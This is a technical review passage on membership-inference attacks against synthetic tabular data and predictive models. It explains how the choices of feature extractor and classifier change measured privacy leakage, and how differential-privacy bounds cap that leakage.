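# How the attack classifier and feature extractor change measured privacy leakage in membership-inference evaluations

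## What a membership-inference evaluation measures and where the evaluator's choices enter

A membership inference attack is a procedure for guessing whether a particular record was in the data used to train a model or produce a synthetic dataset. A synthetic dataset is a table of artificial records made by a generator, a program that learns the statistical patterns of a real table and produces new rows that resemble it. A hospital or a statistics office can then share the artificial rows and keep the real ones private. Privacy researchers and data holders run membership inference attacks on synthetic datasets and predictive models to find out how much they reveal about individual people. Members are records that were in the training data, non-members are comparable records that were not, and the target record is the one whose membership the attacker wants to know.

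Knowing that someone's record is in a dataset can reveal private information about them. Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synth-MIA*, give the example of an insurance company that takes a hospital's public synthetic cancer dataset and tests whether a new applicant was among the patients whose records were used to generate it. If the attack works, the insurer learns the applicant's diagnosis, even though the hospital released no real records. Predictive models carry the same risk. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that anyone who learns that a patient's record was used to train a model for a disease may infer that the patient has the disease.

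### The membership game

Evaluators measure this risk with a game adapted from cryptography. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) catalogues its many variants. A challenger plays the data holder, and an attacker tries to work out what the challenger did. In practice the evaluator plays both parts, and so knows the right answers.

*Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020) describes a membership-inference test for synthetic data. The attacker picks a target record. The challenger draws n − 1 other records from the population, then flips a coin to decide whether to add the target or another random record. The dataset has n records either way, so its size doesn't reveal whether the target is included. The challenger trains the generator on these records and gives the attacker a synthetic dataset sampled from it. The attacker then guesses whether the target was in the training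 data.

For a predictive model, the challenger usually flips the coin after training. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines such an experiment, in which the coin determines whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the population. Blind guessing wins either game half the time, so the evaluator plays many rounds to see whether the attacker does better than chance.

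These rules leave room for choices that change the result before anyone designs an attack, including the choice of target record. Salem and colleagues note that randomly drawn targets measure average privacy, while targets the attacker chooses measure something closer to the worst case. Stadler and colleagues found that randomly chosen records were almost perfectly safe under generators with no formal privacy protection, but that one outlier in a Texas hospital dataset was almost perfectly detectable in the output of CTGAN, a neural-network generator.

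The evaluator also chooses what the challenger redraws between rounds. Most evaluations sample a new dataset each time. But Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, argue that a data holder releases one model trained on one dataset, and that a record that stands out in that dataset may not stand out in another. They kept the rest of the dataset fixed and varied only whether the target record was included and the random starting point of training. With the generator Synthpop and the Adult dataset of census records, the usual procedure missed 94% of the records that their fixed-dataset procedure marked as high-risk.

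### How the attacker learns to guess

The standard way to infer whether a person's record was in the real data behind a synthetic table is to practice on shadow models. These are imitations of the target model or generator that the attacker trains on their own data, where membership is known. Shokri and colleagues developed the technique for predictive models, and Stadler and colleagues adapted it to synthetic tables. *Achilles' Heels* (Meeus, Guépin and colleagues, 2023) describes a common form of it, which runs as follows for a single target record.

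1. **Sample reference data.** The attacker takes a pool of records from the same population as the private data and draws many small datasets from it.
2. **Train with and without the target.** The attacker adds the target to half of these datasets and a random other record to the other half, then trains a copy of the generator on each.
3. **Produce outputs.** Each trained copy generates a synthetic dataset. The attacker labels it "in" or "out" according to whether the target was in the training data.
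4. **Extract features.** A function, the feature extractor, turns each synthetic dataset into a vector of numbers.
5. **Fit the attack classifier.** The attacker trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the vector.
6. **Guess on fresh outputs.** The attacker puts the released dataset through the same extractor and the fitted classifier, and reads off a guess or a score.

Training the generators takes nearly all of the computing time. Meeus and colleagues needed between 1.5 and 6 hours per target, so evaluating every record in a dataset of 1,000 would take up to 250 days. Their evaluation also needed a lot of data. Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), in *ReMIA*, count 75,000 records in it, for training sets of 1,000.

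Feature extraction and fitting the attack classifier take comparatively little computation, and they give the evaluator the most freedom. Scassola and colleagues remark that shadow-model attacks differ in precisely these two respects. In *TAPAS*, Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues (2022) write the attack as a composition C ∘ φ, where the feature map φ takes a dataset to a vector and the classifier C takes that vector to a guess. Two evaluators could share every shadow dataset and still report different amounts of leakage because they chose a different φ or C.

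Suppose, for example, that a hospital dataset has 1,000 patients with a mean age of 45 and a standard deviation of 20 years, and the target is 97. Replacing an average patient with the target raises the mean age by 52/1,000, or about 0.05 years. The mean age of 1,000 randomly drawn patients varies from sample to sample by about 0.63 years, twelve times as much. If the extractor keeps only the mean age, no classifier will reliably detect the target. Now suppose that nobody else in the population is over 90 and that the generator copies the age range of its training data. An extractor that records the maximum age then reveals that the target was in the training data whenever the generator produces a patient older than 90.

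Stadler and colleagues state that a membership-inference attack can succeed only if the target's presence has a detectable effect on some feature and the synthetic data has preserved that feature.

The classifier still has to use what the extractor keeps, and the choice of classifier matters when the vector contains the maximum age alongside several hundred irrelevant numbers. Logistic regression adds up weighted features. A random forest combines many decision trees, which split the data at thresholds such as "maximum age above 90". K-nearest neighbours compares the new vector with the most similar training vectors, which may be similar for reasons unrelated to the target. A weak result may therefore mean that the data are safe, or only that this extractor and classifier missed the signal, so a measured result is a lower bound on leakage.

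Shadow modelling of this kind can reasonably be criticised for assuming that the attacker knows which generator the hospital used, since the insurer in the example would not. Ward and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should concentrate on attackers who have only the synthetic data and perhaps some reference records, because a hospital can keep the details of its generator secret. Houssiau and colleagues regard knowledge of the generator as the most common assumption and as consistent with good security practice. For a hospital auditing its own release, assuming that the attacker knows the generator seems the safer starting point, because the hospital has the generator available to test and because a test that relies on secrecy stops being informative if the details become known.

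### A whole dataset or one record's output

What the attack classifier takes as input depends on what the attacker can see. In the pipeline above, each example is a whole synthetic dataset, a single table with thousands of cells. The label concerns one fixed target, so each new target requires new shadow training sets and a new classifier.

In the attack on predictive models by Shokri and colleagues, the attacker submits a record to the target model and receives a prediction vector, which lists a probability for each class. The attack classifier takes this vector and the record's true label and outputs "in" or "out". Models often behave differently on records they were trained on, typically predicting with more confidence, and the classifier learns to recognise the difference. A single shadow model supplies a labelled example for every record the attacker puts through it, member or non-member,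 so training examples are much easier to obtain than in attacks on generators. The attacker also has far less output to analyse. Stadler and colleagues consider attacks on generators harder because the attacker must detect one record's influence on the distribution of an entire table from only one sample of that distribution.

The settings overlap because some attacks on synthetic data also score records one at a time. The simplest of those that Ward and colleagues collect measures the distance from the target to the closest synthetic record and labels the target a member if the distance is small. This attack needs no shadow models, but the evaluator still chooses the feature, which is that distance, and the classifier, which is a threshold. *MIA-EPT* (2025) describes a hybrid attack that trains shadow generators but uses features of a single record. These features are the errors that prediction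 models make in recovering the record's attributes, on the hypothesis that members produce smaller errors. Its five-step pipeline also lists feature extraction and attack-classifier training as separate steps.

### From guesses to a score

Suppose an evaluator tests a finished attack on 100 members and 100 non-members and gets these counts.

| | Attack output "member" | Attack output "non-member" | Total |
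|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Non-members | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The arithmetic is the same for a shadow-model attack on synthetic data with a fixed target, but the rows count synthetic datasets instead of people. 100 of the datasets come from generators trained with the target, and 100 come from generators trained without it.

Accuracy is the share of correct guesses, which here is (70 + 60)/200 = 0.65. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack labels correctly, here 0.70. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members, here 0.40. Advantage is TPR minus FPR, or 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. Guessing achieves an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack achieves 1. Yeom and colleagues define advantage as twice the probability of a correct guess minus one, which gives the same value, 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30, because there are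 equal numbers of members and non-members.

Accuracy is easy to misread when the test set has unequal numbers of members and non-members. If 90% of the records were members, an attacker who always said "member" would reach an accuracy of 0.90 without being able to tell the two groups apart. The true-positive and false-positive rates would both be 1, so the advantage would be 0. Salem and colleagues recommend advantage partly because it compares the attacker's success with what prior knowledge alone could achieve.

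Most attack classifiers output a score, and the evaluator has to pick a threshold to turn scores into predictions of who is a member. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids that choice because the curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

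These figures are all averages, which can hide the risk to the most exposed people. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05% (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005), but attack B is practically useless, while attack A is a severe privacy breach for the users it identifies.

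Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR). This is the share of members the attack finds when it may wrongly label only a small, fixed share of non-members as members. This measure can reverse the conclusion drawn from accuracy. They tested a simple attack that labels a record as a member when the model's error on it is low. Against an image classifier, the attack reached 60% accuracy, which looks worrying, but it found none of the members at an FPR of 0.1%.

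Researchers have not settled on what counts as a low false positive rate (FPR). Carlini and colleagues suggest values such as 0.1% or 0.001%, whereas Guépin and colleagues used 10%, and 30% in one difficult experiment. A true positive rate (TPR) at low FPR therefore means little unless the FPR is reported with it. The test set also has to be large enough to measure a low FPR. With only 100 non-members, as in the table, wrongly classifying one as a member gives an FPR of 1%.

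### Privacy gain and differential privacy

Evaluations of synthetic data often report how much protection the synthetic version adds. Stadler and colleagues call this the privacy gain and define it as the attacker's advantage when the data holder publishes the real data minus the advantage when it publishes the synthetic data. An attacker who has the real data can look up the target, so the first term is 1 and the gain is 1 minus the advantage on the synthetic data. The gain ranges from 0 (no protection) to 1 (full protection).

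Oprisanu, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2021), in *On Utility and Privacy in Synthetic Genomic Data*, use the same name for a different scale. Their gain is (1 − p)/2, where p is best read as the attacker's probability of a correct inference, since that fits the values they give for the scale. The gain ranges from 0 to 0.5, and an attacker who guesses at random produces 0.25.

| Attacker | Accuracy | Advantage | Gain, 0 to 1 scale | Gain, 0 to 0.5 scale |
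|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Example above | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Under this reading, and with members and non-members equally likely, multiplying a gain on Oprisanu and colleagues' scale by four converts it to Stadler and colleagues' scale. A gain of 0.25 means no detectable leakage on the former but an attacker who is right 87.5% of the time on the latter, so confusing the two would lead to a serious misreading. The upper half of Oprisanu and colleagues' scale is also odd, because a gain of 0.5 requires an attacker who is always wrong, and such an attacker could be right every time by reversing the answer.

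Differential privacy is a guarantee about an algorithm rather than a test of its output. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) defines a randomised algorithm as ε-differentially private if adding or removing any one record multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε. With a smaller ε, one person's record can change these probabilities less, so the protection is stronger.

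Yeom and colleagues proved that ε-differential privacy limits the advantage of any membership attack to at most e^ε − 1, when the definition compares datasets that differ by replacing one record with another. For ε = 0.1 the limit is about 0.105, so the privacy gain on the 0 to 1 scale should be at least 0.89. Above ε ≈ 0.69 the limit exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage, so it no longer constrains the attack.

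The cap holds only if the software does what the proof assumes. Stadler and colleagues attacked existing implementations of the differentially private generators PrivBayes and PATEGAN at ε = 0.1, and two of the five outliers they tested in the Texas data had a gain below 0.1. The programs read the range of each numerical column and the list of possible categories directly from the private data, so a patient with an extreme value changed the range, much like the 97-year-old in the made-up hospital. After Stadler and colleagues fixed the code, the gain for most outliers met the bound.

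## Why a measured attack result is only a lower bound on leakage

When an attack has little success, the release may be safe or the attack may be poor. To tell which, an evaluator needs to know how well the best conceivable attack would do and how far a real attack falls short of it.

### The best possible attack

For a fixed target record and a fixed version of the membership game, let P be the probability distribution of the released output when the target is in the training data, and Q the distribution when it is not. Any attack that gives a yes-or-no answer is defined by the set A of outputs it labels "member". Its true positive rate is P(A), its false positive rate is Q(A), and its advantage is P(A) − Q(A).

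The best choice of A contains every output that is more likely under P than under Q, and nothing else. The advantage of that attack is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of [P(A) − Q(A)] = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over all possible outputs x. The distance is 0 if the target's presence makes no difference to the output and 1 if P and Q never produce the same output. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2022) shows that this distance equals the best attacker's advantage when a fair coin decides membership. Randomising the guesses doesn't help, because a randomised attack is an average of deterministic ones and cannot beat the best of them.

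This distance is the leakage an evaluator wants to know. It depends on the rules of the membership-inference game. For example, if the attacker already knows the other training records, the output varies less for reasons unrelated to the target, and the distance is on average at least as large as it would be without that knowledge. For a generator such as CTGAN, nobody can calculate the distance directly, because that would require the probability of every possible synthetic table under both P and Q. The evaluator has only samples, so uses features and a classifier instead.

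### What the features and the classifier lose

A feature extractor φ replaces the output x with a vector φ(x). Write φ(P) and φ(Q) for the distributions of that vector with and without the target. The data-processing inequality states that

TV(φ(P), φ(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q)

An attack that uses the features φ computes them from the full output, so it is also an attack on the full output, and the maximum over all attacks already includes it. The same argument works at any fixed false positive rate, so no extractor can raise the best achievable true positive rate at a low false positive rate either.

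Some feature extractors preserve the full distance between P and Q. A reversible recoding of the output does, and so does the likelihood ratio P(x)/Q(x), which is a single number. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) cites the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which guarantees that a most powerful test exists at every false positive rate and that it compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. A good feature vector can therefore be very short, but computing the likelihood ratio requires knowing P and Q.

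The classifier can reduce the measured advantage further. Let A∞ be the advantage the chosen classifier would reach after training on unlimited shadow examples, and let Aₙ be its actual advantage on fresh outputs after training on the n available examples. The shortfall TV(P, Q) − Aₙ then splits into three parts.

| Part | Size | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Feature loss | TV(P, Q) − TV(φ(P), φ(Q)) | The extractor discards evidence of the target |
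| Classifier mismatch | TV(φ(P), φ(Q)) − A∞ | The classifier cannot represent the best rule, or its training method does not choose it |
| Example shortage | A∞ − Aₙ | The attacker has too few shadow examples to fit the classifier well |

Feature loss and classifier mismatch are never negative. Example shortage is occasionally negative, when a lucky training sample produces a better rule than unlimited data would, but the sum of the three cannot fall below zero.

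Reducing one source of error often increases another. Extra features never increase feature loss and may reduce it, but they usually worsen the example shortage, because the classifier has more weights or thresholds to estimate from the same data. Moving from logistic regression to a more flexible classifier reduces the mismatch but usually worsens the shortage too. Training an unlimited number of shadow generators would avoid this tradeoff, but few evaluators can do so at several hours of computing per target.

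*Bayes, not Naïve* (Cherubin, 2017) illustrates the trade-off between keeping all the information in the data and needing more examples to learn from it. The paper studies website fingerprinting, where an eavesdropper guesses from encrypted traffic which web page someone is visiting. The raw record of packet times and sizes contains all the information that any feature could, so the smallest possible error on raw records cannot be higher than on features. Yet with 9,000 recordings of 100 pages, the paper's error estimates were higher on the raw records than on hand-designed features, because there were too few examples to benefit from the extra information.

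An attacker may also have too little reference data. In *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) studied attacks on an algorithm that publishes a noisy average of n records drawn from a normal distribution. They proved that an attacker may need on the order of n + n²ρ² reference records, where ρ measures the added error, to compete with one who knows the population exactly. Ignoring constant factors, that is 251,000 records for n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5.

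Current attacks use only a small multiple of n reference records. They compute a score that does not depend on the population and use the reference data only to set a threshold, so a larger pool would hardly help them. Haghifam and colleagues conclude that existing audits may underestimate the risk. Their proof concerns averages with noise shaped by correlations that the attacker does not know, and it does not establish the same gap for generators of synthetic tables. If the attacker knows the correlations, the attack in the example needs on the order of 4 records instead of 251,000.

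### Two features that work only together

To illustrate the three parts, suppose an extractor summarises each synthetic dataset in two features, f₁ and f₂, each 0 or 1. The features agree in 80% of non-member cases and disagree in 80% of member cases. This could happen if the target changed the relationship between two columns without changing either column by itself.

| f₁, f₂ | Share of non-member cases | Share of member cases | Best guess |
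|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 40% | 10% | Non-member |
| 0, 1 | 10% | 40% | Member |
| 1, 0 | 10% | 40% | Member |
| 1, 1 | 40% | 10% | Non-member |

The best rule is to guess "member" when the features differ. It has an accuracy of 0.80, a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20, so its advantage is 0.60. The total variation formula gives the same answer, since the two distributions differ by 0.30 in each of four rows and half of 1.20 is 0.60.

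Without f₂, the remaining feature is 0 half the time and 1 half the time in both groups, so the distance between the groups is 0 and every classifier has an accuracy of 0.50. The whole shortfall is feature loss, which more shadow data cannot reduce.

With both features, the measured advantage depends on the classifier. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of f₁ and f₂ to a probability, with the weights fitted by maximum likelihood. Each feature is 1 equally often among members and non-members, so with unlimited examples, moving either weight away from zero lowers the likelihood. The fitted weights are therefore exactly zero, every dataset gets a probability of 0.5, and the attack does no better than random guessing. The features still allow an advantage of 0.60, all of which is lost to classifier mismatch.

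The limits of a weighted sum explain only half of that mismatch. A linear rule that answers "non-member" when both features are 1, and "member" otherwise, has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.60, for an accuracy of 0.65. Maximum likelihood optimises the probability of the labels rather than the number of correct guesses, so it does not select this rule.

A decision tree of depth two has no such trouble. It splits on f₁, splits each branch on f₂, and reaches 0.80. Logistic regression gets there too if the evaluator adds the product f₁f₂ as a third feature. The weighted sum

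ln 4 × (−1 + 2f₁ + 2f₂ − 4f₁f₂)

equals ln 4 when the features differ and −ln 4 when they agree, which correspond to membership probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The product carries no new information, because anyone could compute it from f₁ and f₂. It raises the measured advantage from 0 to 0.60 purely by removing classifier mismatch. An evaluator who sees a result improve after adding a feature therefore cannot conclude that the old features lacked the signal.

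Adding 100 more features, each an independent coin flip unrelated to membership, leaves the best possible accuracy at 0.80, because a classifier could leave them out. But k-nearest neighbours uses every feature when it measures the distance between two datasets, for example by counting the features on which they differ. Two datasets typically differ on about 50 of the noise features, give or take 5, while f₁ and f₂ together contribute at most 2. The nearest neighbours are therefore mostly datasets whose coin flips happen to match.

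Without the noise, and with plenty of examples, a single nearest neighbour reaches an accuracy of 0.68 and a vote among 25 neighbours reaches 0.80. With the noise and 1,000 shadow examples, these figures fall to about 0.52 and 0.53. In principle, the loss comes from having too few examples, because a neighbour that matched on every coin flip would restore the signal, but the flips have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many for any set of examples to cover.

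The tree now struggles too, because standard algorithms choose one split at a time, and at the first split neither f₁ nor f₂ looks better than noise. The algorithm will nearly always start with a useless feature. An exhaustive search over all 5,151 pairs of features would easily find the right pair from 1,000 examples, so an attacker using the right method could still detect the signal. Experiments are needed to determine how real classifiers behave on real synthetic data.

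### Estimating the limit for every classifier at once

For a fixed set of features, the Bayes error, R*, is the smallest error rate that any classifier can achieve, including classifiers the evaluator has not tried. When members and non-members are equally likely, the best possible advantage is 1 − 2R*. In the two-feature example, this advantage is 0.60, so R* is 0.20.

Cherubin's method estimates R* from the error of the simplest nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the single closest training example. It relies on an inequality that Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published in 1967. For two classes, if R_NN is the error of this classifier with unlimited training data, then

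R* ≥ ½ (1 − √(1 − 2R_NN))

In the example without noise, R_NN is 0.32, so the square root is 0.60 and the bound is 0.20, which equals the true Bayes error. In general, the bound can be lower than the Bayes error.

Estimates of the smallest achievable error let researchers compare feature sets without choosing a classifier. For Tor traffic with no added defence, Cherubin estimated this error at 20.8% with the features of a 2006 attack and 6.2% with those of a 2014 attack. The two attacks also used different classifiers, but the estimates suggest that better features account for a large part of the improvement.

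*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) takes a more general approach, estimating the Bayes error R* from the error of a universally consistent learning rule. The error of such a rule approaches R* as the number of training examples n grows, whatever the distribution of the data. Under mild conditions, k-nearest neighbours is universally consistent if k grows without limit while k/n approaches zero, as with k = log n.

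Both methods are guaranteed to be accurate only with unlimited data. Cherubin and colleagues stress that no estimator can guarantee its accuracy at a given sample size for every distribution. In one of their simulations, which added noise to a secret number, the nearest-neighbour estimate came within 5% of the true error after 333 examples, while a method that tallied how often each output occurred needed 35,016. They also built a system in which neighbouring outputs always belonged to opposite secrets. On that system, k-nearest neighbours did worse than random guessing over a range of sample sizes and needed 62,325 examples to converge, while the tally needed 22,908. They advise running several estimators and using the one that converges fastest.

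The noisy version of the two-feature example shows how badly this can mislead a privacy evaluation. With 1,000 shadow examples, R_NN is about 0.48. By the Cover-Hart formula, the Bayes error would then be at least 0.40 and no classifier could exceed an accuracy of 0.60, but the correct rule reaches 0.80. Cherubin's safeguard is to check that the estimate stays below the error of every known attack on the same features and levels off as the training set grows. In this example, the estimate would look flat at any practical training-set size, and the check would pass unless somebody had already tried the right pair of features.

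A nearest-neighbour estimate that is lower than the classifier's error is therefore good evidence that the classifier is underperforming, but the lack of such a gap is much weaker evidence that the classifier has found all the leakage. Even a perfect estimate would cover only leakage through the chosen features.

### Upper limits from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits all features and all classifiers, because it constrains P and Q themselves and no later processing can push them further apart.

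The common (ε, δ) version of the definition allows a small extra probability δ on top of the factor e^ε. Applying it to the set of outputs that an attack labels "member" gives a bound that appears in *That which we call private* (2019):

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With δ = 0, an attack that mislabels 0.1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 0.27% of members when ε = 1 and at most 5.5% when ε = 4.

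The limit on advantage that Yeom and colleagues proved, e^ε − 1, follows by subtracting FPR from both sides with δ = 0. That gives (e^ε − 1) × FPR, which is largest when FPR is 1. The result is loose because TPR cannot exceed 1 either. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, obtained a tighter limit by also applying the definition to the outputs that the attack labels "non-member". With δ = 0, the two conditions are

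FPR + e^ε (1 − TPR) ≥ 1
(1 − TPR) + e^ε FPR ≥ 1

Adding them gives (1 + e^ε)(1 − advantage) ≥ 2, and rearranging gives

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

When δ is non-zero, the numerator becomes e^ε − 1 + 2δ. *That which we call private* gives an intermediate result that equals 1 − e^−ε when δ = 0.

| ε | e^ε − 1 | 1 − e^−ε | (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
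| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.393 | 0.245 |
| 1 | No limit | 0.632 | 0.462 |
| 4 | No limit | 0.982 | 0.964 |

The two-feature example proves that no formula depending on ε alone can give a tighter limit than the last column. No row of the example's table is more than four times as likely in one group as in the other, so publishing just those two features would satisfy the definition with e^ε = 4. The limit is then 0.60, and the best attack reaches it exactly.

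For a particular algorithm, the true leakage can still be far below the general limit. Mahloujifar and colleagues analysed DP-SGD, which adds noise to every training update. In one setting with ε = 4, they showed that no attack could have an advantage above about 0.36, whereas the general limit for that ε was about 0.97. The 0.36 bound is for a game that adds or removes the target record. For a game that swaps the target for another record, they double the bound to 0.72.

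A measured attack gives a lower bound on the true leakage, and a privacy proof gives an upper bound. If an attack on a generator with ε = 4 measures a leakage of 0.05 and the general limit is 0.96, we can't tell from the gap alone whether the attack is weak or the limit is loose. But if the measured value is reliably above the limit, some assumption of the proof is false. Stadler and colleagues found implementation faults in PrivBayes and PATEGAN this way.

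In *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms*, D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026) audited the published code of PrivDPR, which releases synthetic networks under a privacy guarantee for each node. They derived statistically valid lower bounds on ε from its outputs, and these bounds exceeded the claimed value. They computed a range of network statistics on every released graph and tested each one separately. The choice of statistic could determine whether a test detected the violation, so an auditor who used only one might have missed it. They therefore treat an audit that finds no violation as evidence about the inputs and statistics they tried, not as proof that the guarantee holds.

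A result above the limit can also come from a flawed test. The derivation assumes members and non-members are independent draws from the same population. Humphries and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption, for example by taking members from one group of similar records and non-members from another. Their attack then inferred membership perfectly, even against models trained with differential privacy. Differential privacy limits the influence of a single record, and the guarantee still held because the attack could exploit what many related records had in common. Similarly, if all the members come from one hospital and all the non-members from another, a high advantage may reflect differences between the hospitals.

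### When chance inflates the result

All these inequalities concern an attack's true advantage, which is its average over endless rounds of the game. An evaluator estimates it from a limited number of guesses, so the measured value can exceed the true leakage by chance. For example, an attack that guesses by coin flip on 100 members and 100 non-members will reach an accuracy of at least 0.57 about 3% of the time, giving a measured advantage of at least 0.14 even if there is no leakage. Only the lower end of a confidence interval, computed on examples not used to choose the attack, is strictly a lower bound on leakage, and it holds with the stated confidence.

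Cherubin and colleagues, for example, reanalysed timing data from the chips in European passports to see whether an eavesdropper could recognise a particular passport. For two countries where an older tool had found no evidence of leakage, their classifiers reached accuracies of 51% and 54%, which they read as leakage the tool had missed. But each dataset had only about 1,000 examples, and their method doesn't produce confidence intervals. The 51% result is well within the range of chance, though 54% is more suggestive.

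According to the review *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), many audits of differential privacy use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which come from the exact binomial distribution, but some report no interval. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) compared lower bounds from Clopper-Pearson intervals with known true values in 14,400 cases, and none exceeded the true value.

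Even with a perfect attack, a valid lower bound can be too low to be useful. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) shows that the largest finite ε an audit can report grows only logarithmically with the number of test examples. With 1,000 members, 1,000 non-members and δ = 0, the highest finite estimate is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, before accounting for sampling error, even if the algorithm's true ε is 20.

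## Choosing how a dataset is turned into features

Feature extractors for synthetic tables differ mainly in how specific they are to the target. Some compute the same summary of the whole table whoever the target is. Others count only the synthetic records that resemble the target, or measure the statistics that a generator copies from its training data. The choice of extractor can nearly double the measured leakage when the classifier stays the same.

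### Summaries of the whole table

Stadler and colleagues built three extractors that summarise the whole table. The naive extractor records the mean, median and variance of each numerical column. For each categorical column, it records the number of distinct categories and the most and least frequent categories. That makes three features per column, or 45 for the 15 columns of Adult.

Naive features can reveal the presence of a target with a very large numerical value. Suppose 1,000 hospital bills have a mean of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $100,000, and the target's bill is $10.05 million. Replacing an average patient with the target raises the mean by $10,000, about three times as much as it usually varies between samples, and makes the variance eleven times as large. Naive features are much less useful for detecting the 97-year-old in the earlier hospital example, because they include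 neither the maximum nor the minimum.

The histogram set counts the records in each category or numerical bin of every column. One person adds about one record to one cell per column, which is easier to detect when the cell normally holds few records. Because the training and synthetic samples are both random, a cell's synthetic count varies from one release to the next by about 22 if the cell normally holds 500 of 1,000 records, and by about 1.4 if it normally holds one.

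Suppose the target is the only person in the population with a particular category, and the generator samples each column from the frequencies in its training data. If the target is in the training data, the category has a frequency of 1 in 1,000, so it appears in 63% of synthetic datasets of 1,000 records (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the target is not, it never appears. The histogram cell for this category alone therefore gives the attacker an advantage of 0.63. In the naive feature set, the category only adds one to the number of distinct values, which is harder to interpret because other rare categories also appear in some synthetic datasets and not in others.

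If the generator preserves relationships between columns, the correlation set can reveal a target whose values are each common but whose combination is unusual, which histograms cannot do. It turns each category into its own yes-or-no column and computes the correlation between every pair of columns. Suppose two unrelated categories each contain 1% of 1,000 patients. One patient who belongs to both raises their correlation by about 0.10, while the combined chance variation from drawing the training and synthetic samples is about 0.045. The drawback is that 100 columns produce 4,950 correlations.

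An evaluator can also join the three sets into one long vector, called an ensemble. This loses no evidence, but it puts a few dozen naive features among thousands of correlations. A random forest usually considers only a random subset of features at each split, so it may often miss the useful ones.

### One generator under different features

Stadler and colleagues compared their three feature sets on the Texas hospital data and on Adult. They attacked five outliers and five randomly chosen records in each, using raw and synthetic datasets of 1,000 records. The attacker had 10,000 reference records and trained 10 shadow models. All reported results come from a random forest with 100 trees, so the comparison varies the features but not the classifier.

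The simplest generator they tested, IndHist, learns how often each value occurs in each column and then fills every column independently. On Adult, its lowest privacy gain for any target was 0.64 with naive features (an attacker advantage of 0.36), but below 0.32 with correlation features (an advantage above 0.68). The most exposed target also changed, so an evaluator who used only naive features would have underestimated the leakage and misidentified the person most at risk.

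No feature set worked best in every case. On the Texas dataset, the attack with naive features brought the gain below 0.3 for three of the five outliers when the generator was CTGAN, but it worked less well on the same three people under IndHist, where the gain reached 0.77. Histogram features were the most effective overall against the differentially private generators whose code copied ranges and categories from the private data.

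The correlation result is surprising because IndHist ignores relationships between columns. Stadler and colleagues explain it by arguing that synthetic data can reproduce characteristics that the generator does not explicitly model. They expect strong correlations in the real data to reappear even when the generator samples each attribute independently.

This cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose half of all patients smoke and the same half have lung disease, so the real correlation is 1. A generator that fills the two columns independently gives both traits to about a quarter of its synthetic patients, and the expected correlation is 0. Independent sampling does preserve combinations that are common simply because each of their values is common, but that is a weaker claim.

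The way the extractor encodes categories offers a likelier explanation. The correlation set includes correlations between categories of the same column. If two such categories have shares p and q, their correlation is

−√( pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q)) )

This depends only on the frequencies, which IndHist does copy. If a rare category is missing from the synthetic table, its column is constant and its correlations are undefined, so the software must substitute a placeholder. A target with a rare category can therefore change many correlation features at once, which makes it easier for a random forest to find one of them.

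Correlations gave the strongest attacks on Adult, although in principle the histogram should have been enough. IndHist draws each column separately from a frequency table, so the probability of a synthetic dataset depends only on how often each value appears in it. The likelihood ratio is then a function of the histogram, and correlations cannot add any evidence, except about where numerical values fall within their bins. The gap probably reflects how easily the forest learned from each feature set, or chance, since there were only ten shadow models.

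### Counting records that match the target

Houssiau and colleagues proposed features that depend on who the target is. A targeted counting query measures the share of synthetic records that match the target t on a chosen set of attributes S:

Q(D) = (number of records x in D with xₛ = tₛ for every s in S) / |D|

The extractor computes this for many sets S. An example helps compare it with the other extractors. The target is over 65, smokes and has diabetes, and there are three synthetic datasets of eight records each. Dataset A contains every combination of the three attributes once. In dataset B, the smokers are exactly the people over 65, and half of the people in each age group have diabetes. Dataset C contains two copies of the target's combination and two copies of each combination with only one "yes".

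| Feature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
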